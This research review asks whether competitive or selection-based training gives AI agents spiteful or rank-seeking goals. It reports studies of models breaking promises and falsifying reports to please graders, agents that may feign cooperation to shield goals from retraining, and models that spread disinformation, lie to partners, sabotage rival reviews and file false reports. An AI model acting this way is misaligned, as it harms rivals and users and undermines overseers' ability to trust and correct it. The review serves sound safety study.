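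*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) reports another kind of negative weight, in simulated prey that inherit reward weights for predators and for other prey. In one run, most prey evolved a negative weight for predators, which the paper calls fear. One lineage in that run relied mainly on staying in groups and coexisted with another that relied mainly on escaping alone. In two other runs, prey evolved a positive weight for predators and a strong attraction to other prey. These weights appear to concern encounters with other animals, not how well those animals do, so prey that avoid predators gain nothing from a predator's hunger unless it makes the predator less dangerous.

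Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent knows exactly what the others earn, which is rarely true outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) addresses how to get agents to cooperate when they cannot observe each other's rewards. Hidden rewards would also make it harder for an agent to act on a dislike of others' success, but a selection process could still reward harming others, because the system that compares agents has all their scores.

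Developers have also begun to apply selection to agents built on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends PBT for groups of such agents to discover useful specialisations and avoid depending on any single agent. It adds that agents in most real systems have interests that partly conflict and partly coincide, so their interactions are general-sum.

*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) models a population in which selection acts on prompts, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Each agent's fitness is its average score against the current population. In each generation, the system creates new agents by merging existing prompts, then removes the same number of agents, with lower-ranked agents more likely to be removed. The interactions need not be zero-sum.

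If agents do not play against themselves, this setup almost exactly matches Schaffer's test for finite populations, and the dilution rule applies. Ranking favours a prompt that sacrifices points to harm its opponents only if the population or the sacrifice is small. The model also includes a fixed panel of opponents exempt from selection, so that its designers can tell whether the agents are improving.

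No published experiment seems to have shown that selection for individual success gives learning agents a negative weight on others' rewards. The Cleanup and Harvest setup, with its population of 50 agents, could test this with only small changes. Researchers could evolve individual reward networks twice, once with copying across all 50 agents and once with copying only among the five in each match, and report the weights. If the other players do not change their behaviour in response, the theory predicts a weight of about −0.02 on every other player's points in the first case and −0.25 in the second.

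## Whether a trained drive to win becomes a goal in itself

Even if selection gave the agents in Harvest a reward weight of −0.25 on every other player's points, it would still be unclear what they had come to want. One agent might value its rivals' losses, another might tag whoever is nearby out of habit, and a third might tag only because tagging brings reward. All three could behave the same way during training.

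### Four routes to a spiteful goal

In 2023, Macé and colleagues proposed four ways training could favour a spiteful goal. Spite can work as a commitment if opponents can detect it and back down, as in the output market.

Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, meaning that a spiteful agent tends to score well whatever its opponents believe. Competitive training most clearly makes this possible, whether agents play zero-sum games or developers keep only the highest scorer.

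A model might instead learn spite from people. If developers train it to reproduce the choices of someone who retaliates even when it gains them nothing, a goal of getting even will predict those choices well. A model could also learn to treat every deal as a contest by imitating negotiators who aren't spiteful, because negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's, a mistake psychologists call the fixed-pie error.

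A goal or rule that worked in training can generalise badly. Suppose two agents play the same game many times, and each threatens to stop cooperating forever after a single defection. If the threat works, neither defects, so the punishment never happens and training cannot soften it. A partner who later defects by accident would face a punishment far harsher than is needed to deter defection.

These routes may lead to different kinds of spite. Macé and colleagues distinguish a general wish to frustrate others, vengefulness towards wrongdoers, and hostility towards a particular group. They suggest that many zero-sum games could favour the general wish, while training with several agents could favour harsh punishment and then a taste for punishing. They note that vengefulness is found everywhere in people, but an unconditional wish to harm others is rare.

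They list excessive concern for status as a separate motive that could also make conflict worse. It could arise in much the same ways. When the reward goes to whoever finishes first, wanting to finish first tracks the reward even more closely than wanting the others to lose. Human writing also describes many people who want to be first.

### Early motives and final objectives

A competitive phase early in training matters more if the motives it creates survive later training. Following an analysis by Evan Hubinger, Macé and colleagues consider two cases that differ in path dependence. Path dependence is the extent to which an agent's goals depend on the course of its training and not only on where the training ended.

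If path dependence is high, the agent first acquires a loose collection of motives that help it earn reward. Some of these develop into a fairly coherent goal. By then the agent understands how training works and realises that it can best serve its goal by scoring well until training ends. Further training can't easily remove the goal, because the agent already does whatever earns reward.

If path dependence is low, the agent's goals depend only on which networks score best on the training objective and on the network's inductive biases, not on the order of events in training. Inductive biases are the network's tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others that score equally well.

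Suppose an agent plays a million competitive games and then trains on cooperative tasks for just as long. If path dependence is high, the goal of finishing ahead could become fixed during the games, and the agent might later cooperate only to protect that goal from further training. The result would be the same with the cooperative tasks first if path dependence is low.

To prevent spite when early motives persist, a developer has to predict which motives a training environment will create and what goal they will turn into. If path dependence is low, so that only the final objective matters, the developer just has to get that objective right, provided that the network's biases don't favour an agent that merely pretends to share it. Competitive training is still unsafe in that case, because an agent that faithfully adopted the objective of outscoring everyone else would have a reason to harm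 them.

The evidence is limited and mixed. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preference for the features of their first goal, which suggests some path dependence. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for path dependence in language models. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained existing models further, on small, specialised datasets, which also made the models behave worse outside that data. They then varied the learning schedule for one such dataset to see whether a different training path would produce a model that fitted the data as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

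But they also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The path taken within fine-tuning seems to have mattered little compared with the effects of earlier training. Results from a few schedules on one dataset can't settle what happens over a full training run, in which an agent's goals first form.

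A proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, depends on the same question. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* accepts that flawed reinforcement learning may select for bad motives and suggests steering training towards a fairly harmless one, a controlled form of reward-seeking. Like the 2023 proposal to reduce spite, this would work only if developers can predict which motives their training will create.

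### Why winning might become an end in itself

Training strengthens whatever leads to reward, and in a zero-sum game, beating the opponent always does. An agent that came to want victory for its own sake would earn no less reward, so training would never discourage that goal.

Experiments from 2022 showed that when two goals earn the same reward, an agent can learn the wrong one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. An agent trained on zero-sum games could likewise learn to pursue either its own success or its opponent's failure.

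The coin experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained to win would learn the goal of scoring well or the goal of finishing ahead. Running to the right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, but wanting a rival to fail is not obviously easier to learn than wanting to succeed. Most language models also practise many tasks without any rival. A goal of scoring well applies to those tasks too, but a goal of finishing ahead does not. The argument that winning becomes a goal in itself is therefore stronger for an agent that has only played competitive games than for a general model that has played a few.

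Simplicity might also favour winning as a terminal goal. A single wish to finish ahead can replace separate rules for hundreds of games. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, a penalty on game-specific rules similarly favoured evolved preferences. An agent that treats winning as a means also has to work out what winning is good for each time. Macé and colleagues similarly suggest that wanting to punish may be simpler than calculating when punishment will deter.

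Simplicity is a good reason to doubt that an agent learns a long list of separate habits, but it is a weak reason to expect the agent to value rank over score. "Score as many points as possible" is as short a rule as "beat the others", and it doesn't require the agent to keep track of anyone else. A model that already reasons at length before acting can also consider what winning is good for with little extra effort, which would stop it from wasting effort on victories that earn nothing.

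Humans are the best evidence that a competitive motive can outlast its original purpose. Revenge probably evolved because it deters attacks, yet Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues in which people took revenge in economic games even when they knew they would not meet the other player again. When people decide how severely to punish, they also care more about whether the punishment fits the offence than whether it will prevent another one. People who explain their revenge as deterrence may be rationalising it.

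### Writing a reward function and learning from one

The researcher Steven Byrnes objects to using evolution as a model of AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the code that programmers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained agent. Evolution doesn't correspond to any part of training in this comparison, because programmers design the code.

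Evolution shaped an innate reward function, which makes pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and a brain that learns from those rewards. The models of evolved spite describe what natural selection would favor in such a reward function, not the goals that a brain or a neural network will develop as it learns from the rewards. In most AI training, an engineer writes the reward function, and it contains a preference for others' losses only if the engineer puts one there, deliberately or not.

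This weakens any argument that goes directly from "evolution made people competitive" to "competitive training will make AI competitive". Humans are still evidence, though. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes holds that all human desires, including compassion and a sense of justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. On that view, a person can learn to value something that isn't innately rewarding. A child whose parents praise her whenever she wins may grow up wanting to win even when nobody is watching. Her upbringing resembles competitive training much more closely than natural selection does.

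Changing an agent's experiences may also not be enough to change its goals, because those depend on the reward function as well. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes rejects the idea that developers could make an advanced AI safe simply by raising it in a loving family. An agent could train among helpful partners and still learn to resent their success if its reward fell whenever they did well.

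Byrnes's comparison fits self-play better than it fits population-based training. He accepts that automated searches will adjust some settings, such as the size of a network, but doesn't count this as evolution because humans still design the main algorithm. In Capture the Flag, selection adjusted only the size of rewards that the designers had chosen, but in Harvest it could also change their sign. Selection in Harvest was therefore doing part of what evolution did for animals, so the evolutionary models apply more directly to it.

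In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, but he is concerned with sudden jumps in ability, not goals. Byrnes expects it to be very difficult to give an AI the intended goals whether engineers or an automated search design the learning algorithm, and he doesn't claim that engineered reward functions solve the problem.

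### Why winning might remain a means or a habit

Reward can change what an agent does without becoming the agent's goal. An agent that has often earned reward by blocking its opponent may block in familiar situations without considering whether doing so will earn reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people are too quick to assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of his argument, presents a reply from the pseudonymous writer gwern that even a simple learning algorithm, with no concept of reward or of the environment, can produce a network that plans ahead to obtain reward, because planning earns more of it.

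Turner's argument applies less strongly to rank-seeking than to reward-seeking, because it concerns the reward signal itself. The agent may never observe that number, but it can usually observe whether it has won. An agent could learn to value winning because thoughts about winning led to actions that earned reward, and still be indifferent to the reward itself.

A capable agent may instead want to win only because it knows that the developers reward winning. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for such a motive, which they call reward-seeking. They studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its coding task without that tool.

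The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when told that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and 9% when told the reverse, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier checkpoint. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, reports a similar change in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports.

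This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes earns reward. It also suggests that competitive training might produce a reward-seeker rather than an agent with a terminal goal of ranking first. A reward-seeker trained this way would try hard to win, but if it believed the grader now rewarded losing, it would try to lose. An agent with a terminal goal of ranking first would still try to win, unless losing one game helped it win later ones.

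However, the model had no rivals in this experiment, and the results can't show whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. A rank-seeker that expected to compete again after training could seek approval for the same reason.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses a broader term, fitness-seeking, for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Its *Fitness-Seekers* separates such motives from rote habits, such as always writing the expected answer into a program when its tests are faulty. When developers copy only the best agents, a fitness-seeker has to outrank others to be copied. If developers had room to copy every agent, it would lose interest in the others' scores.

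A drive to win can be harmful even if it is only instrumental. As long as only some agents advance, an agent that wants to win only in order to advance has as much reason to sabotage its rivals as one that values ranking first in itself. Whether winning is a goal in itself matters most for agents that will work with former rivals, or with people, long after the competition ends.

Spite also requires an agent to represent how well others are doing. A chess program can win by comparing board positions, without representing its opponent as wanting anything. Macé and colleagues say they would have less reason to work on spite if networks turned out not to learn motives based on others' satisfaction or frustration, even after long training in games where interests partly conflict. They expect such motives to be more likely when an agent can easily observe what others want.

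This objection is weaker against rank-seeking than against spite. An agent needs to know only the two scores, which many games display, to want to outscore its rival. Language models also start competitive training with concepts of rivals, victory and humiliation that they learned from human text. They would not have to discover that an opponent has welfare, though they could know this and still be far from caring about it.

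### When narrow training spreads

Experiments since 2025 suggest that what a language model learns in one setting may not stay there. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reviews this finding and its main follow-ups. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes how later teams produced the same effect with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

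*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* investigates why a model that learns to give bad medical advice becomes harmful across the board. It notes that experts failed to predict this result in a survey registered before it was known. The paper finds that being generally harmful is a more stable and more efficient solution than giving only bad medical advice. A research update on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how the team produced models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. To do this, they had to penalise changes in the model's answers on other subjects.

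This supports one part of the simplicity argument, since a broad disposition can be easier for a network to learn than a narrow habit. It doesn't show that competitive games would produce such a disposition, or that the disposition would concern rank. The training examples in these studies were harmful in themselves, unlike a winning chess move, and someone who plays to win at chess may be generous afterwards.

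Whether competitive training spreads may depend on why narrow training spreads at all, and researchers still disagree about that. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations:

- Fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character, or persona, that the model had already learned to imitate.
- The model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply.
- The effect comes from properties of the training process itself.

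The persona explanation and the context explanation both suggest that how an agent wins matters. Winning by skill might strengthen the character of a good player, and winning by deceit or sabotage the character of someone who harms others more generally. If the training process itself is responsible, the content of the games may matter less. None of these studies compared agents that won by skill with agents that won by deceit or sabotage.

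*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that separately fine-tuned models show similar patterns of internal activity associated with misalignment, and that pushing a model's activity along such a pattern changes its behaviour. Researchers could check whether self-play moves a model in the same direction. If it did, that would suggest the model had learned more than how to win. But even a broadly malicious model might not have high rank as a goal. It might harm someone who was already far behind, or help a stronger rival harm someone else.

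The size of the spread is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that measured rates of emergent misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also warns that some remedies only hide the problem, so that models pass standard tests but still misbehave when triggered by a particular context. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the effect with other training methods and objectives.

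### A choice between more for everyone and a lead

A direct test would give an agent a chance to pay for a lead. Let w be the value it places on each point that the others lose on average:

U = own payoff − w × the others' average payoff

Offer the agent either 10 points for itself and 10 for each of the others, or 9 for itself and 5 for each of them. The first option is worth 10 − 10w and the second 9 − 5w, so the agent will take the second only if:

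9 − 5w > 10 − 10w, or w > 0.2

If the others' payoff in the second option is x instead of 5, the threshold becomes 1/(10 − x). An agent that accepts when x is 5 but refuses when x is 8 has a w between 0.2 and 0.5.

If the agents had adopted their evolved rewards as goals, the test could distinguish between the two predictions for Harvest. An agent with a weight of −0.25 on each of four other players has a w of 1, so it would take the 9 points. With a weight of −0.02 on each, w is 0.08, and the agent would refuse unless giving up 1 point lowered the others' average by more than 12.5.

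Taking 9 and 5 doesn't reveal a spiteful preference, because the choice also turns a tie into a lead. Other offers, here with a single rival, help to separate the motives:

| The agent gets, the rival gets | Alternative | Who takes the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 9, 5 | An agent with w above 0.2, or one that would pay 1 point to be ahead |
| 10, 8 | 9, 3 | An agent with w above 0.2, but not one that cares only about its own payoff and its rank |
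| 10, 10 | 8, 8.5 | An agent with w above 1.33 |
| 10, 10 | 9, 15 | An agent with w below −0.2, which values the rival's gains |
| 10, 10 | 9, 10 | Nobody who understands the offer and values points |

In the second row, the rival already ranks below the agent, so only the lead can grow, from 2 points to 6. Suppose an agent values each point of its own at 1 and each point of lead at m. Its choices then match those of an agent with:

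w = m/(1 + m)

This is always less than 1, so no concern for the lead is strong enough to make an agent accept the 8 points in the third row. Accepting would leave it with fewer points than before and put it behind. Accepting is therefore strong evidence of spite, but refusing doesn't rule spite out, because an agent with milder spite would refuse too.

The fourth row lets the agent be generous, which addresses Watson and colleagues' criticism of games where players can only harm others or do nothing. The fifth row detects agents that choose at random or misread the offer.

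When an agent has several rivals, their average payoff may not determine its rank. If four rivals average 5 points, they might all have 5, or two might have 10 and two might have 0. An agent with 9 points comes first in one case and third in the other. An experimenter who wants to measure rank-seeking therefore has to state each rival's payoff.

To test whether the motive is terminal, the experimenter can repeat the offers while removing the instrumental reasons to want a lead. In the new test, the agent will never meet the others again, so it gains nothing from a reputation or from weakening them. Nobody will rank the players, and the result will not affect which agents the developers keep. An agent that took the 9 points before and now takes the 10 was treating its lead as a means. If it still takes the 9, it may have a terminal goal, or it may be repeating a habit from training. Presenting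 the same choice in an unfamiliar form, such as dividing working hours instead of points, would make habit a less likely explanation.

### Models that recognise the test

All this assumes that the agent believes what the experimenter tells it. Unlike a small game-playing network, a language model can suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised a conflict between a grader and a user as a test. One chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. A model that reasons like this might take 10 points for everyone because it expects evaluators to approve, and telling it that nobody is ranking the players might only make it more suspicious.

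Fine-tuning a model to believe a claim avoids stating it in the prompt, where the model may doubt it. Researchers could use this method to study the drive to win by training two copies of a model on different sets of documents. One set would describe graders who reward finishing ahead and users who want the highest combined score. The other would swap the two goals. Each copy would then choose between 10 points for both players and 9 points for itself with 5 for the other player.

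If the first copy took the 9 points in 80% of trials and the second in 10%, the model would be choosing what it believes the grader rewards, which suggests reward-seeking. If the rates were 80% and 75%, its belief about the grader would hardly matter, and a drive to finish ahead, spite or habit would explain the choice better. Further documents could then describe games that are neither graded nor ranked, to test whether the preference persists.

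The documents have to say that the two parties want opposing things, because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early version of the method, Højmark and colleagues used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model read that European law favoured a certain coding style, it adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a model that read only that graders reward finishing ahead might conclude that users want this.

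The method has worked on models whose motives the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified each copy's target on short programming tasks. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader more than the original did, with an average gap of 86 percentage points compared with 33. A similar check for rank would start with models trained to value a lead, a rival's loss or only their own score.

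But the fine-tuning can change behaviour in unintended ways. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Documents about rivalry might similarly make a model more competitive, or more wary of seeming competitive. In some settings, the models also did not reliably recall the new beliefs. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested.

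Experimenters also can't assume that a model has accepted the situation just because it expresses no doubts. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

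## Experiments with language models that compete

Researchers can test whether a model is selfish, rank-seeking or spiteful by letting it give up some of its own reward to harm a rival. In most experiments with competing language models, though, the models either could not harm a rival or stood to gain by doing so.

### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people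 thought of both messages.

On new products, candidates and stories, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.1% to 57.5% of comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of misconduct. In the table, the first post-training figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
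| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

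Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The largest relative increase was 188.6%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts after text feedback. Some other large percentages come from very few messages. For example, misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% after ordinary fine-tuning, which is about five more pitches out of 1,024.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback raised its win rate by 5.9 points and its misrepresentation by 14.0%.

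El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies. Misconduct rose in 13 of 20 measurements, which covered two models, two methods and five behaviours, compared with 18 of 20 for the audience with biographies. Populism and misrepresentation increased with both audiences, while the other results were mixed. The trained Llama was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

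The models could not harm their rivals directly, because a model never saw the competing message and could not change it. In the election task, both messages promoted the same candidate, so an attack on "the radical progressive left" did nothing to discredit the other message. The models misled buyers, voters and readers. A model would have written the same pitch whether its goal was to sell more, to come first or to make the other message lose.

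Competition may not have caused the misconduct either. A model trained to maximize its rating from the same audience, without a competing message, might have learned the same exaggerations. El and Zou did not include that comparison.

### Climbing a ranking

Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained models on rank alone in *RLRF*. In their contests, five agents start with the same short document and revise it for 30 rounds to rank higher for a search query. After each round they see the order of the documents but not the scores, so the size of a lead has no effect.

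The researchers produced training data by having copies of a model compete on 450 queries and taking the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked documents from each round. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text of a pair and less likely to write the other.

Equally matched agents would each come first in 20% of rounds. A trained version of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model came first in 75% of rounds against untrained copies of itself and 60% against other untrained models. Trained versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen won 49% to 59% of rounds against their own copies, but only 24% to 34% against other models, where Llama did no better than its best rival.

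Training without contests worked less well. When Mistral learned from a ranking of several revisions of one document, it won 58% of rounds against copies of itself and 29% against other models. Mordo and colleagues conclude that a good competitor has to learn about its opponents as well as the ranking software. But the contests could supply up to 30 pairs of documents for each query instead of one, so the extra data may explain some of the difference.

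In most rounds, the trained agents also stayed closer to the original document than the untrained ones. Training on rank therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. The judge may matter more, since the ranking software measured how well a document matched a query, whereas an invented detail could sway El and Zou's simulated buyers.

In these contests too, an agent can't lower a rival's score, because the software compares each document with the query separately. The only way to overtake a rival is to write a better-scoring document, so aiming for a high score and aiming for a high rank lead to the same revisions. To tell the two aims apart, a researcher could offer the agent a change that would raise its own score slightly but raise a rival's enough to put the rival ahead. The agent would accept if it were aiming for a high score and refuse if it were aiming for a high rank.

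### Greed without a reward for winning

Models can learn to take from each other even when their reward does not depend on finishing ahead. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each player for its own payoff in three two-player games. The algorithm compared a player's result with its own results in repeats of the same game, so the player earned no reward for a partner's loss in itself.

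One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other.
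2. Each player sends one message.
3. Both then claim up to ten coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims.

If the players tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins, that player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five. Those five are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

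Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin. A player with the losing hand gained 5 points by doing this, while its partner lost 50. A spiteful player would make the same claim, but so would a selfish player, just to gain the 5 points. If the player with the losing hand got nothing for the coins and lost a point by claiming them, it would claim them only if it valued its partner's loss or its own relative position.

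Piche and colleagues compared this training with two alternatives, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training rewards | Each player's points when paired with its own kind | Its points against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
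| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Rewarding the sum produced agents that cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment produced agents that cooperated until their partner became greedy. It replaces the usual advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected, with:

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

A₁ is the agent's advantage, A₂ is its partner's, γ makes distant rounds count less, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent. Training favours actions that help the partner if those rounds went well, and actions that hurt the partner if they went badly. When β, γ and the sum multiply to −1, the partner's loss counts as much as the agent's own gain, as it does for an agent that maximises relative payoff.

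A method designed to sustain cooperation therefore rewards harm after a run of poor results. Macé and colleagues fear that a model could acquire a taste for punishment in a similar way. In one game, an agent trained with the method punished a greedy partner and cooperated again once the partner did. Piche and colleagues did not test whether such an agent would still punish when it had nothing to gain.

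The punishment protected the agents. Another model, rewarded only for its own payoff, learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. When it trained the same way against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, it learned to exploit its partner. It sometimes lied about which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the lie.

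The averages overstate the method's reliability. Two of the eight Qwen training runs ended with the model acting greedily, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text.

### Cooperation without extra training

Existing language models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games without training them further. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

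In the basic prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a model values each of the other player's points at v of its own. In the final round, when nobody can retaliate, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile if:

3 + 3v > 5, or v > 2/3

Cooperating with a defector is worthwhile if 5v > 1 + v, or v > 1/4. A selfish model (v = 0) and a spiteful one (v < 0) will both defect whether the other player cooperates or defects. Defection therefore doesn't show whether a model is selfish or spiteful, but cooperation in the last round is evidence against both.

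Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round 9 of 10, then never in round 10, which suggests that its earlier cooperation was a means to an end. Affonso interprets the Claude models' behaviour as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have applied the logic of a last round.

The models were not all tested in the same way. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. The other 16 also played one another. After an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time, the lowest rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time, the highest. The difference in testing probably explains little of that gap.

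Cooperation also changed sharply between generations. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. These results are a poor guide to how the newer models these companies have since released will behave.

Scores on auctions and other competitive games varied much less, with an index of competitiveness ranging only from 0.28 to 0.38. But the index measures how models bid, so two models with the same score could give very different weight to rank.

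### Sabotage that may pay

Other experiments give models a way to harm particular rivals. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scientific conference in which 50 agents submit papers and review each other's. The conference accepts the top 27% of papers. A reviewer can score a rival's paper two levels below the honest score, with a 1% chance of an audit that leads to a two-round suspension.

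Some agents belonged to alliances of five and could also give their allies' papers the top score. The instructions normally told alliance members to count their allies' accepted papers as well as their own when reviewing. In another version, the instructions told them to count only their own. The researchers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash with no additional training, and ran each version five times. The table gives the share of opportunities for sabotage that reviewers took.

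| Model | Conditions | Reviewers outside alliances | Alliance members |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Everyone may submit three papers | 12% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | Higher past scores allow more papers | 20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Three papers, members count only their own | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen | Everyone may submit three papers | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen | Higher past scores allow more papers | 11% | 32% |
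| Qwen | Three papers, members count only their own | 15% | 26% |

Alliances make sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer's sabotage removes a paper from the accepted list, and any of 100 rejected papers is equally likely to take its place. If the reviewer has two papers among the 100, they gain 0.02 acceptances on average. If they belong to an alliance of five members with two papers each among the 100, the alliance gains 0.1 on average, and the reviewer's risk of an audit is the same.

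When members counted only their own papers, this additional incentive disappeared, but 44% of the gap between members and other reviewers remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A numerical agent that maximised its own acceptances showed no such gap. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to in-group bias, which other researchers have also found in language models.

The models may also have misunderstood what the alliance was for. The prompt still identified members as part of an alliance and listed their allies' papers, so a model could reasonably infer that it should help its allies. Members continued to give their allies' papers the top score in about 95% of cases.

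If the models understood their instructions, selfishness alone can't explain the results. The results don't show whether members wanted outsiders to fail or their allies to succeed. Reviewers who had submitted no papers that round would provide a better test, because lowering a score could not win them a place. DeepSeek agents submitted nothing in about 7% of their decisions as authors, but Li and colleagues do not report a separate sabotage rate for reviewers who had submitted nothing.

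*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied whether agents would misuse a tool for reporting rule-breakers. Agents competed for votes on social media posts, for users' preference between chatbot answers, or for fish in a shared lake. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed its target from the competition, even if the accusation was false.

Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. The researchers had fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code, and had told others to win aggressively or to misuse the reporting tool. The fine-tuned agents, based on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, had never trained on competition or reporting. Yet in the social media and chatbot simulations, their reports were false much more often than those of agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS-120B filed mostly false reports in the same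 two simulations.

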